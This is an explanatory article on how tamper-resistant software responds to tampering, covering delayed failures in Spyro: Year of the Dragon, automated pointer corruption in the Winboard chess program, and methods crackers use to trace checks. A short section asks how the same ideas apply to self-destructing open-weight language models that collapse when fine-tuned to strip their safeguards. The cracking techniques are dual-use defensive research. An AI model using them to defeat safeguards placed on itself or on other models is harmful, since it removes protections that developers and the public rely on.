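# Immediate crash, delayed failure and hidden degradation as responses to detected tampering

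## Why an immediate crash shows where the check is

Tamper-resistant software checks while it runs whether anyone has altered its code or data, and reacts if someone has. Game publishers use it against piracy. Pay-TV companies, music services and makers of electricity meters also have reason to use it, since the person holding the device could gain by changing the program inside. Removing such protection is usually called cracking. A cracker is someone who does it, and a crack is the resulting altered copy or patch.

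A program that stops as soon as it detects tampering stops right beside the check, while the cracker is watching. Tan, Chen and Jakubowski (2006), in *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, argued that nearly all the effort had gone into detecting tampering, although many successful breaks of commercial systems had started from a crude response to it. To hide the check, some designers made the program fail later or only on some runs, while others let it keep running but made it work worse.

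### An attacker who owns the machine

Most computer security, such as a firewall or a virus scanner, protects a computer's owner against outsiders. Software protection instead defends a publisher's program against its recipient, who may be an adversary and who controls the hardware it runs on. InformIT's book chapter *What Is Surreptitious Software?* puts no limit on what the recipient can do. They can read the instructions without running them, change whatever they like, and run the program in a debugger, which executes it step by step, pauses it on request and shows the contents of memory. Encryption gives only limited protection because the processor cannot execute encrypted instructions, so the decrypted ones must be in memory at some point. *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* (Bryant, Atallah and Stytz, 2004) points out that an attacker can take repeated snapshots of memory and piece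 the program together from them.

Researchers call this adversary the man at the end. In *Engineering Code Obfuscation*, Collberg assumes that he knows everything about the protection, including its source code, and has good tools for analysing it. Under these assumptions, he eventually breaks every protection, and the defender can only delay him. But a game earns most of its revenue shortly after release, so a few extra weeks without a crack may be all the publisher wants. This suggests judging a tamper response by how much of the cracker's time it takes up.

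Failed attempts also carry no penalty. If a change makes the program crash, the cracker can restore the original file and try something else, with no limit on the number of attempts.

### Detection, response and failure

Tan and colleagues split a tamper-resistant system into two parts, tamper detection and tamper response. Tamper detection checks whether code or data has changed. One common method is a checksum, a number computed from the bytes of a section of code. The programmer stores the correct value in advance, the program recomputes it while running, and a mismatch means someone has altered those bytes. Tamper response is whatever the program does next. In a careful design, the detection code sets a covert flag somewhere in the program's data, and the response code reads it later, so the detection code never calls the response code directly.

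The response and its visible effect can also occur at different places in the code, which makes three sites in total. The detection site is where the program detects the change. The response site is where it does the damage, for instance by overwriting a value that it will need later. The failure site is where the damage becomes visible, for instance when the program uses that value and stops. A cracker normally sees only the failure site but wants to find the detection site or the response site, because they can disable the protection at either one.

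### A crash at the check

Tan and colleagues illustrate the worst arrangement with one line of code, a version of an example that Christian Collberg and Clark Thomborson had also used:

`if tampered_with() then i=1/0`

Detection, response and failure all happen on one line of code. The line calls `tampered_with()`, and if the function returns true, the program tries to divide one by zero. The processor cannot do this, so the program stops.

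Suppose a cracker has removed the part of a game that asks for the original disc, and the game now crashes. They run it again in a debugger, which halts at the division that caused the error and displays its address. A conditional jump just before the division skips it when `tampered_with()` returns false, so the cracker now knows what the function is for. They can remove the protection by overwriting the jump so that the program always skips the division, or by rewriting the function so that it always returns false. They don't need to understand how the checksum works, and the only equipment they need is a debugger, as Tan and colleagues remark.

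Moving the division into its own function would hardly help. A debugger also lists the call stack, the chain of functions that have called one another and not yet finished. If the checking function is in that chain, the cracker can trace the crash back to it.

A localization signal is information in a failure that helps a cracker find its cause. The address of the crash and the call stack are both localization signals, and in the one-line example they are about as strong as they can be. A cracker can also find the line without running the program. Ordinary programs hardly ever divide by a constant zero, so searching the file for that instruction turns up every copy of the check, even if a hundred are scattered through the program.

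A crash can help an attacker find the check even if it doesn't happen on the same line. *A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection*, by Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, considers an attacker who alters a single register (a small storage slot in the processor), sees a crash soon afterwards and can easily connect the two. The paper also describes a method for tracing crashes that happen further away. The attacker saves the complete state of the running program just before a suspicious branch, then runs it from that state several times along different paths. If most of the paths crash at the same spot, the cause probably lies before the branch, so the attacker repeats the process from an earlier one. This gradually narrows down where the response is, even when the location of the crash reveals little. The method requires crashes that happen reliably and fairly soon, since otherwise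 each round reveals little or takes too long.

A set of lecture slides, *What is tamperproofing?*, slightly rearranges the same division. The program holds a variable with the value 10. When a checksum fails, the program sets a flag and carries on. Code elsewhere reads the flag and changes the variable from 10 to 0. Later, the program divides 10 by the variable, as it does on every run, and this time crashes. The debugger still halts at a division, but the division is now a normal part of the program, so a search for odd instructions would miss it. The cracker has to find out what set the variable to zero, and then why. They can do this, for example by having the debugger halt whenever anything writes to that variable. The defender hoped only to make this more work than reading the line above the crash.

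### A quick verdict on every attempt

An instant crash also gives the cracker a fast test. *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2007) compares cracking with debugging, in which one locates the origin of the unwanted behaviour, alters it, tests the result, and repeats the cycle if the result is wrong. If the program crashes at the moment of detection, the test may take seconds. A cracker who understands very little of the program can then try one change after another and keep those that don't lead to a crash.

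A cracker with thirty plausible changes to try, each taking a minute to test, can test them all in half an hour. Tan and colleagues imagine a program that fails only after a day, so that testing the same thirty changes takes a month. They compare the delay to the pause that a password system inserts between tries. The comparison is imperfect because a password system can often run on a machine that the attacker does not control, whereas a cracker can run thirty copies side by side, or set the clock forward if the delay depends on the clock. Delay therefore makes each attempt harder, but how much harder depends on what triggers the failure.

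A cracker can also learn from the absence of a crash. If every check runs at start-up and every failed check stops the program at once, then a copy that is still running after five minutes is a working crack, and the cracker can publish it with some confidence. If failures may come late, five minutes without a crash don't show that the crack works. Anckaert and colleagues apply the familiar point from software testing that tests can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot prove there is none. A cracker may therefore publish a crack that works at home but breaks on other people's computers, then lose some standing among other crackers and have to start the cycle again.

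### What a designer can vary

Designers who don't crash the program immediately can vary when it fails, how far from the check it fails, whether it fails on every run and what form the failure takes. These choices overlap, but each hinders the cracker in a different way.

Delay is mainly meant to obscure the verdict. It also makes the check harder to locate, because the program executes a great deal of unrelated code before it fails. Bryant and colleagues recommend a delayed reaction for this second reason, so that the attacker has to spend time tracing it back to its cause. Distance in the code between the check and the failure weakens the localization signal most directly. A long delay does not guarantee that distance, because a program could wait an hour and then crash in the function that did the checking, with the call stack intact.

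A cracker, like someone hunting a bug, starts by reproducing the failure, which is harder when the place where the program fails depends on chance. In one example from *What is tamperproofing?*, a program with a corrupted variable fails at one division if the system clock shows an even number of seconds, at another if the program's process ID is even, and otherwise at a third. The same tampering may therefore cause crashes in different places.

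Randomness can also help the cracker. Anckaert and colleagues describe a program that uses one licence check in 90% of cases and a different one in the rest. If the rare check appears purely at random, a cracker who removes only the common one has still done a good job, because a user who meets the rare check can restart the program and hope to avoid it. Tying the rare check to particular inputs or hardware makes the crack less useful, since the same users meet the check repeatedly. Some tools can also record everything a run depends on, including the clock and the order in which parallel parts of the program ran, and then replay it. Anckaert and colleagues concede that a perfect recording would make the run repeatable, but they argue that such tools can need a lot of memory and that the cracker would still have to find other copies of the check.

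Dedić and colleagues also use a threshold. They scatter many checks through the program, which responds only when a set number have failed (half of them in their worked example). A cracker who disables a single check sees no change in the program's behaviour, so they can't confirm that they found one.

A crash makes it obvious that something is wrong, but slow running, missing features or wrong results may not. Dedić and colleagues count all of these as tamper responses. The patent *Guards for application in software tamperproofing* covers a similar range, from an immediate halt to a corrupted value that has no effect until the program next reads it, when it may cause a calculation error. A degraded response, which leaves the program running but makes it work worse, can keep a cracker from realizing that there is anything left to look for.

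Tamper detection sometimes produces false positives, firing on an untampered copy or against a legitimate user. The lecture slides give the example of someone who forgets a password and loses their home directory after three tries. When the failure is less obvious than that, an honest customer too may well blame the problem on bad programming.

All four choices assume a cracker who works backwards from failures, but a cracker can also find or defeat the check in other ways. Programs rarely read their own code as data, so a checksum routine stands out, and Dedić and colleagues note that an attacker can trap such reads. The slides describe a stronger attack, in which a modified operating system gives the checksum routine the original code while the processor executes the altered version. The routine then detects no tampering, so the response never starts, however well hidden it is.

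### The same question for language models

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. At each step the software measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output (the training loss), works out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as a multiplier that controls the size of the adjustment. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, which the user can return to. Developers cannot recall a released model, and fine-tuning can remove its safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Some researchers have therefore built self-destructing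 models, which are meant to collapse, losing their general abilities, when someone fine-tunes them for harm. That person owns the machine, as the cracker does, and can watch the loss at every step and go back to a checkpoint. Does the collapse give them the same information as a program that crashes at once?

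## Spyro: Year of the Dragon and its four layers of protection

The PlayStation game *Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage* (1999) had copy protection, which checks that a game is running from an original disc. Crackers defeated it in a little over a week. For the sequel, *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* (2000), the developer Insomniac Games kept the copy protection and added checks for changes to the game's code. Crackers needed over two months to produce a working patch for the sequel. The main source for this case is *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (Dodd, 2001), by the programmer who built the protection.

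Dodd estimates that most games make 30 to 50 percent of their sales in the first two months. *Spyro 2* made about half of its sales up to December 2000 in that period, and *Syphon Filter*, which another studio released mid-year, made 30 percent even without holiday sales. The European version of *Year of the Dragon* went on sale a month after the American one and its crack also appeared a month later, so both versions held out for roughly the same time. Insomniac only hoped to slow the crackers down, since as far as Dodd knew they had got past every earlier technique.

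### Checks on the code in memory

Insomniac first looked for a way to strengthen the copy protection. Running it repeatedly during play would have made it harder to remove, but each run needed exclusive use of the disc drive for about ten seconds, too long to add to a level's loading time. The team also considered reloading the game's start-up file from the disc during play to check for changes, since cracks usually replaced that file with one that opened with the crackers' own title screen. But this would also have lengthened loading times, and the crackers could have hidden their changes elsewhere on the disc.

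Dodd instead computed checksums only of code already in memory, so he could put the checks anywhere in the game. He copied the checksum code into every place that used it, because a cracker could have disabled all the checks at once by disabling a single shared function. He also wrote several slightly different versions, so that a search for one pattern would not find them all, and mixed them with code that did other work. He doesn't know how many of these differences survived the compiler, which often simplifies a programmer's code while translating it into machine instructions.

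Checksums are meant to catch accidental errors, and a cracker can get round them. After changing code protected by a 16-bit checksum, a cracker can adjust 16 other bits to restore the original checksum. Dodd therefore ran several checksums over the same code, each with a different starting point and step. One might read every byte and another every third byte, so an adjustment that preserved the first checksum would probably change the second. A cracker could in principle find an adjustment that preserved them all, but only after finding every check.

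Dodd also used the same weakness to protect the stored checksums, which a cracker could otherwise have replaced with ones that matched the altered code. Dodd chose each expected checksum in advance, wrote it into the code being checked, and inserted a filler value that made the code produce that checksum. A cracker then couldn't change the stored checksum without changing the computed one as well.

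Other measures were meant to make cracking tedious. Insomniac masked the code on the disc so that crackers could not find the checks just by searching the disc. The checksums also interfered with debugging, because a debugger usually pauses a program by overwriting one of its instructions. A cracker who paused the game this way changed its code, which set off the protection, and then had to restart both the game and the debugger.

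### Damage in another level

Dodd expected that halting the game immediately would reveal the protection, but waiting too long would have let people play most of the game with an incomplete crack. He used four layers that acted at different points in the game. The first, the copy protection, stopped a plain copy very early. Once a cracker had removed it, the game seemed to work for some time. Dodd describes what the other three layers did but doesn't itemize them.

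In *Year of the Dragon*, the player collects dragon eggs and gems, which open later parts of the game. When a check failed, the protection took some of them away. It mostly did this in levels other than the one on the screen, so the player might not notice until much later, when a door that should have opened stayed shut. Here the response site was the code that removed the egg, and the failure site was the door. Small losses added up until the player could make no further progress, and it was hard to tell when they had begun.

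More obvious effects happened less often. The protection corrupted callbacks, which are stored references to functions that the program will run later, and this made the game crash in odd ways. The European version switched at random between its five languages. The switching didn't stop anyone playing, but Dodd thought that a frustrating game could put pirates off more effectively than one that broke completely.

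A failed check in one part of the program also made checks elsewhere fail. The game had a core and a number of overlays, sections of code that it loaded only when it needed them. The overlays checked one another as far as possible, and one that found a change altered data in the core so that every later checksum would fail. If a cracker changed one instruction in the first level's overlay, a check there would detect the change and alter the core. Checks in the third level's overlay would then fail too, even though that overlay was unmodified. A cracker who traced the damage back to one of these checks would find nothing wrong with the code around it. The altered data served as the covert flag that Tan and colleagues later described, but they automated the insertion of delayed failures, while Dodd placed his responses by hand.

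TCRF's *Spyro*, a page on a fan-run wiki about hidden game content, lists many more effects. The pause menu may stop working, portals may lead to the wrong levels, and a merchant may charge the player again for past purchases. During the final boss fight, the game sends the player back to the first area, removes all their progress and erases the saved game. The page describes the effects as getting worse as the player progresses, but it also marks the list as needing checking.

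In one response, a fairy called Zoe, who normally gives advice, told players that they had a modified copy of the game. Her message revealed that the faults were deliberate, but not which check had fired or where it was.

### A bet on how crackers test

Dodd assumed that crackers didn't play much of the games they cracked. They would play to the point where the protection they knew about had stopped them, see that the game now continued, and release the patch. Many of the people who downloaded it would play even less, because they copied games out of habit and only looked at them briefly, and would then report that the crack worked. As long as everyone believed it worked, nobody had a reason to make a better one.

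This seems to have been a good guess. The crackers released several patches that didn't work. People wasted discs on them, and *Year of the Dragon* became the most discussed game on the copying forums until the real crack appeared. Some blamed the cracking groups, while others insisted that the faulty cracks were fine because they had seen nothing go wrong. A pirate with a misbehaving game couldn't easily tell whether the crack was incomplete, they had applied it incorrectly, or the disc had burned badly.

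According to Dodd, the crackers then apparently spent quite some time playing the game before they released the final crack, to avoid being caught out twice. The late failures therefore made each attempt slower to test. Many of them depended on where the player was and what they had collected, so someone had to play the game to trigger them rather than just set a clock forward.

But a game that is hard to crack also attracts more effort. Dodd points out that crackers enjoy a challenge, and that the prestige of being first grows with every week a game remains uncracked. Paradox, the group that released the working patch, thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection.

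### Late failure and free play

Dodd later thought that a partial crack let people play too much of the game. Faster damage might have alerted the crackers sooner, but he concluded that Insomniac had been a little too cautious.

WellPlayed's *Victim of Piracy* recounts how far one player got in a pirated copy. Its author received the copy in early 2001, at the age of four, and reached the final boss. The game then went back to its first area with 0 percent completed. The child thought this was an error, spent weeks getting back to the boss and lost everything again. The fairy explained that the copy was pirated only after this second reset. The author wrote this childhood memory down about 17 years later, so the details may be off, but the reset matches the one described on the wiki. The author eventually bought the game, years after the two months that Insomniac had been trying to protect.

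The conflict is hard to avoid because a later failure takes crackers longer to find but also gives pirates more free play. If a faulty crack runs properly for ten hours, a cracker has to play for ten hours to discover the fault, and everyone who downloads it gets ten hours of the game for free. The best time for the failure is after the cracker has stopped testing and before the pirate has had enough of the game, but Insomniac could only guess when either would happen.

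Layers help to some extent because the failures don't all have to happen at once. A few missing gems or a sudden change of language can spoil the game early without convincing anyone that the crack has failed, and the loss that blocks progress can come later. Dodd wanted the game to be impossible to play for long and the cause to be hard to identify. The final boss seems late for the decisive failure, at least if the aim was to make people buy the game.

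### What the protection cost Insomniac

Adding the protection took one programmer three to four weeks. Dodd had also spent some time over the previous six months thinking about methods and responses. He puts the total at slightly less than two percent of the game's budgeted programmer time. The protection also added an hour to preparing the data for a disc, which then took about three hours, and the extra steps introduced mistakes until the team automated what it could.

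The usual debugging tools set off the protection, so the rest of the team could no longer debug a protected version and Dodd had to do it himself. Testing was harder too, because Insomniac had designed the effects to look like bugs. A tester who saw an egg disappear might report an ordinary bug when the protection had triggered by mistake. The team therefore wrote a separate test plan, which would have been very useful to a cracker. It listed every place that could trigger the protection, how long the effect would take to appear, what it would be and where to look for it. Testers went to each place, waited, and checked that nothing had happened.

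False positives were Dodd's biggest worry. He set up the protection so that Insomniac could leave it out of a build by changing one setting, and he admits that it sometimes seemed unreliable. TCRF's *September 4th, 2000 build* describes a build made ten days before the final American version that has neither the protection nor the fairy's warning. Insomniac may have added the protection in those last days, or may have switched it off for that build.

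Some players later set off the protection without trying to crack the game. In *Submission #4456*, Nitrofski (2014) describes trying to complete it as fast as possible on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Nitrofski was planning and recording precise movements in advance, and had worked on the run for nearly three months when a door failed to open. During a different level, the game had removed the egg that the door required, because the emulator did not imitate the PlayStation accurately enough to pass the checks. Another enthusiast fixed the emulator, but the recorded movements no longer worked in the fixed version, so Nitrofski had to start again.

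Two years earlier, Crash41596 and Hutch (2012) had submitted a run that stopped at the final boss. In *Submission #3589*, they blamed "a stupid glitch" that sent them back to the beginning of the game. Nitrofski attributes the failure of earlier runs to the crack protection. Some players who studied the game in minute detail still mistook the protection for a bug, as players of *Titan Quest* did with a different kind of protection. This supports Dodd's claim that the effects were hard to recognize. Both runs used emulators, however, so they don't show that the protection misfired on ordinary PlayStations.

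Owners of a genuine disc could also trigger the protection. TCRF lists cheat-device codes that restore two pieces of unused music, and warns that they set off the protection. The checks correctly detected a change in memory, but could not distinguish a cracker from a player who wanted different music.

### How the crackers got past it

In the end the crackers did not remove all the checks. Dodd isn't sure exactly what they did, but he knew the copy protection was weak because it ran only once, when the game started. He assumes they removed the few checks that ran before it, got past the copy protection, and then restored the original code. The remaining checks found nothing wrong, so the delayed damage never began.

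The late failures had slowed the crackers and led them to release bad patches, but the failures no longer occurred once the checks stopped detecting the crack. Most of Dodd's suggested improvements therefore concern detection. He would run the copy protection as often as practical, from independent copies of its code, and check the program files on the disc as well as the code in memory. He also suggests putting several copies of the game data on the disc and loading from them at random, so that a cracker would have to find and alter every copy to be sure a crack was complete.

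### How much the late failures achieved

Dodd compares two games that differed in many ways. The second had many hidden checks, masked code, obstacles to debugging and delayed responses, any of which could have held up the crackers for weeks. Dodd also thinks novelty is a great advantage in itself, so a less careful but equally new design might have outlasted familiar copy protection. Nobody released the same game with the same checks and an immediate crash, so we can't tell how much of the two months came from delaying the responses.

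The faulty patches are better evidence, because crackers would hardly have released patches that crashed at once. They released faulty ones for *Year of the Dragon*, so they had probably stopped testing before the damage appeared. Hidden checks and masked code would explain slow progress, but not why the crackers thought they had finished. However, Dodd gives no dates for these patches, so they may have delayed the working patch by days or by weeks.

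The effect on sales is much less certain. Dodd writes that the delay must have reduced the impact of piracy, but he has no comparative sales figures for *Year of the Dragon* and concedes that the effect is extremely difficult to measure. The 30 to 50 percent is the share of sales that falls in the first two months, and it doesn't show how many people bought the game because they couldn't get a working copy for free. Techdirt's *Game Devs Trolling Pirates Goes All The Way Back* doubts that the number was significant and calls the effort a waste of the developers' time. The article attributes the protection to the wrong game and has no figures for converted pirates either, but a reader fairly objects in a comment that someone who tries a crack and fails may go without the game.

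*Dungeon Master*, which FTL released for the Atari ST home computer in December 1987, had used delayed failures long before Spyro, and its success is just as hard to attribute to them. Maher (2016), in *A Pirate's Life for Me, Part 3*, describes copy-protection checks in about half a dozen places, including the file that held the game's graphics. A failed check had no obvious effect at first, but minutes later the game became unstable and showed error messages. Crackers circulated one faulty crack after another and took more than a year to produce a complete one. Maher attributes this delay both to the scattered checks and to a bit on FTL's discs that read sometimes as 0 and sometimes as 1, which an ordinary disc drive could not reproduce. In his view, the faulty copies also worked as advertising, because frustrated pirates bought the game. Bell, who developed the software part of the protection,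 writes in *DM copy protection* (2008) that the work took a couple of weeks and that FTL sold more than one copy for every two Atari STs. He concludes that people who claimed they would never pay for a game did pay for this one. A reply on the forum where his statement appears says the game also sold well because it cost less than most of its competitors and was exceptionally good.

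## Winboard: inserting delayed failures automatically

Dodd chose by hand which losses would follow a failed check in *Year of the Dragon*, so another studio could have borrowed his ideas but would have had to redo the work. Tan and colleagues wanted a tool that could add delayed failures to any C program. Programmers had long advised one another to keep the response away from the check, and some commercial products reportedly made a program decay slowly after tampering. But their makers rarely explained how, and the methods generally suited only one program.

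The tool takes a program's source code and a list of detection sites, which someone has to choose. It selects where the program should do the damage and where it should fail, then inserts the code. Tan and colleagues tried it on Winboard, a chess program.

### Four principles and their metrics

Separation in space means the program does the damage in one part of its code and fails in another. Tan and colleagues measure this by the number of function calls between the two. They also want the function that did the damage to have returned before the program fails, because otherwise a debugger would still show it on the call stack.

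Separation in time is the delay between the damage and the failure, measured either in elapsed time or in the number of instructions the program executes in between.

Stealth means that the response code resembles the code around it, so that a scanning tool can't pick it out. The division by zero is very easy to pick out. Code that blends into one program may stand out in another, so any measure of stealth has to compare the response with the program that contains it. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing how often each kind of machine instruction occurs in the two.

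Predictability means that a tampered program will, with high probability, eventually fail, and that the designer controls when and where it fails. A crash while the program is saving someone's work, for example, might do harm the designer never intended. The paper proposes no metric for predictability, although one could count how many tampered runs end in failure.

Predictability conflicts with separation in time. If a failure takes an hour to appear, someone who plays chess for twenty minutes at a time may never see it.

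### Corrupting a pointer

The idea came from ordinary bugs. An early system called HUW seemed to run properly but crashed after about an hour. A mistake in its text-handling code had overwritten part of a shared area of memory, and the program didn't need the overwritten data until much later. A tamper response can deliberately cause the same kind of delayed failure by changing one of the program's own variables. The response code is then a simple assignment, which is very common in ordinary programs.

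Some variables are poor targets because the effect of changing them is hard to predict. If a number normally lies between 3 and 10 and the response sets it to 100, the program might crash, give a wrong answer or carry on as before. Changing a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of other data, has a more predictable effect, and C programs use pointers all the time. If the response sets a pointer to null, which means that it points to nothing, the program runs normally until it next follows the pointer, and then crashes.

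A local pointer belongs to a single function, which uses it within a short stretch of code, so corrupting it delays the failure only a little. A global pointer is available to the whole program. Suppose modules B and C use a global pointer and module A doesn't. If the response corrupts the pointer while module A is running, nothing happens until the program moves on to B or C.

A program may have few global pointers, so the tool creates more. For a global variable `a`, it adds a pointer `p_a` that holds the address of `a`, then changes the code that uses `a` so that it accesses it through `p_a`. The program works as before, but any function that used `a` will crash once the response has corrupted `p_a`. The designer can protect a function from crashing this way by leaving its uses of `a` unchanged. *Tamper Response Mechanism* (2007), a Microsoft patent application for the same system, adds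 that a designer can repeat the step to create a pointer to `p_a`, and so on.

Each extra pointer slows the program down, because the processor must look up an address before reaching the data. Tan and colleagues say that the designer can limit this slowdown but give no figures. In *Iterated Transformations and Quantitative Metrics for Software Protection*, published three years later, Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan measured the effect of a similar change on three standard test programs. After one round, the programs took between 1.06 and 1.57 times as long to run, with the chess program taking 1.27 times as long. After five rounds, they took between 2.9 and 8.6 times as long. These are worst cases, since the tool converted variables throughout each program, including ones it used constantly. A designer who converts only a few global variables should lose much less speed.

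### Choosing where to do the damage

The tool could corrupt a given pointer anywhere in the program. To keep the search manageable, it chooses among whole functions rather than single lines of code. It starts with every function as a candidate and then rules out the unsuitable ones.

The tool rules out every function that uses the variable, because if one of them did the damage, the program would fail in that same function. It also rules out every function that calls one of these, directly or indirectly, because a caller that did the damage would still be on the call stack when the program crashed. To find the callers, the tool builds a call graph, which has an arrow from each function to every function it calls.

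Finally, the tool rules out functions that are closer to a failure site than a minimum distance set by the designer. Tan and colleagues knew of no way to work out from the code alone how long the program takes to get from one function to another, so they ran the program and recorded when it entered and left each function. From this recording, the tool calculates the average distance between any two functions, both in time and in function calls.

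Tan and colleagues give an example call graph with five functions. `main` calls `f` and then `h`. `f` calls `g1`, then `g2`, and then uses the pointer `p_a` to store 3 in `a`. This makes `f` the failure site, so the tool removes it from consideration. It also removes `main`, which called `f` and is still waiting for it to return when the program crashes. This leaves `g1`, `g2` and `h`, where the example ends.

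Suppose the tool put the corruption in `g2`. When `g2` finishes, the program returns to `f`, which immediately dereferences the pointer and crashes. `g2` is no longer on the call stack, but it was the last function to run, so a cracker would probably look there first. `g1` is slightly better because `g2` still has to run before the crash. A sensible minimum distance would rule out `g2` and probably `g1`.

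Corrupting the pointer in `h` never causes a failure here, because `f` has already finished when `h` runs and the program ends without calling `f` again, so nothing follows the corrupted pointer. In a larger program that called `f` and `h` repeatedly, `h` might be the best site of all. The call graph can't distinguish these cases, because it shows which functions call which but not in what order or how often. The recording shows the order and number of calls, but only for one run. Tan and colleagues concede that the distances may depend on what the user did and on other chance events. Someone who uses the program differently may therefore encounter the failure sooner, later or not at all.

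### What the experiment measured

Winboard has 27,000 lines of code and 297 global variables that could be corrupted. Tan and colleagues chose one pointer and planted code to corrupt it in 800 of the program's functions, one at a time. They measured how long the program ran before it crashed and how many function calls it made in that time. The results varied by several orders of magnitude depending on the function. The distance rule mostly selected the functions with the longest separation between corruption and crash.

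In the experiment, the program failed about 10,000 function calls after the damage, a delay of some seconds. That many calls could make it hard to guess which function did the damage, but the delay barely slows a cracker who is testing changes. If each test takes ten seconds to fail, trying thirty changes adds five minutes of waiting. A day-long delay would add a month, but the experiment came nowhere near a delay of that length.

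Delays might be longer in practice, because the tests ran automatically and left out functions that run only when someone clicks a particular button. If the program calls a function about once an hour, corruption planted there may take that long to occur. The response could also add a random amount to the pointer instead of setting it to null, and the program might then survive several corruptions before it crashed. *Tamper Response Mechanism* mentions delays from a few minutes to several hours or longer, but does not report a test that achieved them. Rarely used functions also have drawbacks, because many users will never run them and a cracker who suspects a particular button can click it immediately.

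In their abstract, Tan and colleagues describe the failures as probabilistic as well as delayed. But the tested version set pointers to null, and following a null pointer always crashes the program. The tool chose randomly among suitable variables and functions only while building the program, so a cracker who repeats the same actions in the same copy should usually get the same crash. Tan and colleagues mention checks and responses that vary from run to run only as a possible extension, along with games in which the player's aim gradually gets worse.

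They judged the system by their own principles and did not ask anyone to crack it. The experiment therefore measures how far the damage was from the crash, but not how much work that distance would cause a cracker. They also reported no figure for stealth, and argued only that changes to pointers should blend into a program that makes many such changes.

They justify the extra work by arguing that pointer bugs are very hard to find, even for programmers who have the source code, which a cracker lacks. This is plausible, but the cracker has one advantage over the programmer, because the program never needs to change `p_a` after it has started, so any instruction that does is suspicious. Tan and colleagues recognized a version of this problem: in a program with few pointers, a cracker could track them all and remove whatever makes them invalid. They suggest moving global data around while the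 program runs, or corrupting pointers briefly and repairing them before use, so that many harmless instructions also change pointers. They also plant several corruptions in case the cracker finds one. At the time, they were experimenting with damage that leaves the pointers valid but disrupts the data they lead to.

### Estimating the work as a game on a graph

Dedić and colleagues tried to estimate the attacker's work directly. Theorists had already shown that no method can protect every program against every efficient attack, so the estimate was meant to hold only for limited attacks, under stated assumptions. Jakubowski was an author of both this paper and the earlier one, and this paper suggests using the earlier paper's system to carry out the response to tampering.

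The method represents the program as a graph. Each node is a small piece of code, and a line joins two nodes if the program can go from one to the other, so a run of the program is a walk through the graph. The method puts copies of the licence check in many nodes and adds a large number of tamper checks. Each tamper check covers several randomly chosen nodes and fails only when the attacker has altered all of them.

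The model rests on five assumptions. A run of the program resembles a random walk, so it can't stay in one region for long. Anyone who examines a small part of the code or data sees values that look random. Altering code makes the corresponding checks fail, and enough failed checks crash the program. To disable a check, the attacker has to identify every place in the program that starts it. Dedić and colleagues admit that these are idealizations, but expect better methods of transforming programs, or secure hardware, to bring real programs closer to them.

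The attacker plays a game against this graph. At each step they can let the program run, alter the current node, restart, or guess which nodes make up a check. A correct guess disables that check. To win, they must alter every copy of the licence check that the program reaches and keep the program running for a required number of steps. The walk represents what an attacker can learn by experiment, which is the set of nodes they had altered by the time the program crashed.

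Dedić and colleagues work out a case in which every node contains a copy of the licence check and the program crashes only once half of the tamper checks have failed. Suppose each check covers ten nodes. When the attacker has altered 80 percent of the program, the probability that a given check has failed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the program keeps running. At 95 percent, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the program has already crashed. The crash comes at around 93 percent, when about half of the checks have failed. By then the attacker has altered nearly every node, and so learns very little from the crash about which nodes belong to the same check.

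An attacker could crash the program many times and count how often each possible set of nodes was among the altered ones, since the sets covered by real checks should appear slightly more often. If the program has n nodes and each check covers s of them, there are about nˢ sets to count. For a program with 1,000 nodes, that is about a billion sets if each check covers three nodes, and 10³⁰ if each covers ten.

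In another attack, the attacker looks for a single check that failed before every crash, keeping only the nodes they had altered each time. More runs shorten the list of candidates, but also make it less likely that any one check failed in all of them. For a one in ten chance of success, the attacker still has to search about nˢ/10,000 sets.

These numbers are so large partly because the attacker has to alter almost the whole program. A real crack may change a single jump, which checks like these would probably miss. The model excludes this case by putting the licence check throughout the program. Dedić and colleagues expect similar results when only part of the program contains the licence check, as long as the tamper checks cover that part, but they don't give the details. In 2009 Jakubowski and colleagues still considered it an open problem to estimate realistically how long protected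 software would last.

The model also assumes that the attacker learns mainly from walks and crashes, and that seeing the exact contents of memory gives no significant advantage. Tools that record and trace a program's data make the second assumption doubtful.

### Following the data back to the check

Even a long-delayed failure depends on information from the check that triggers it. *A Framework for Understanding Dynamic Anti-Analysis Defenses* (Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about malicious software, which uses similar checks to keep analysts out. Such a program observes something about itself or its surroundings, decides whether the result is acceptable, and responds if it isn't. Information has to pass from each step to the next, even if the steps are far apart in the code, so an attacker who can follow that information can find the check.

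The usual method is taint analysis. The attacker records a run of the program, instruction by instruction. A tool then marks some of the data as tainted and goes through the recording, marking everything the program computed from that data. It can also work backwards from a value to the data that produced it.

In Winboard, the crash happens at an instruction that follows a null pointer. The attacker searches backwards through the recording for the last instruction that changed the pointer, which is the response site. The condition just before it leads to the check. None of the 10,000 function calls in between touched the pointer, so the attacker can ignore them. Both separation metrics count everything the program did between the damage and the failure, but the attacker follows only one variable. A longer delay makes the recording larger, and a full day of instructions might be too much to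 store, but Winboard's delay was only seconds.

eShard, a company that sells a debugger for recorded runs, claims that it can find the exact memory access that corrupted some data and trace a crash back to the input that caused it. This is a seller's account of its own product and it concerns ordinary bugs, but a corrupted pointer looks like an ordinary bug by design.

An attacker may be able to find the checks without triggering a failure. The tool in Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, follows every value that the program computes from the memory holding its instructions. It reports a check if one of these values affects which instructions run next or what the program outputs. The paper gives the null-pointer scheme of Tan and colleagues as one example of what a failed checksum can trigger. A checksum routine reads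 the code whether or not anyone has altered it, so the attacker can look for it in an untampered copy, and delaying the failure doesn't make this search harder.

The prototype found the checks in its authors' own versions of published schemes, which is weaker evidence than a test on commercial products would have been. The method also requires the attacker to observe the whole run, doesn't apply if a remote server does the checking, and can find only checks that ran during the recording. A check in the last level of a long game would stay hidden until someone recorded that level.

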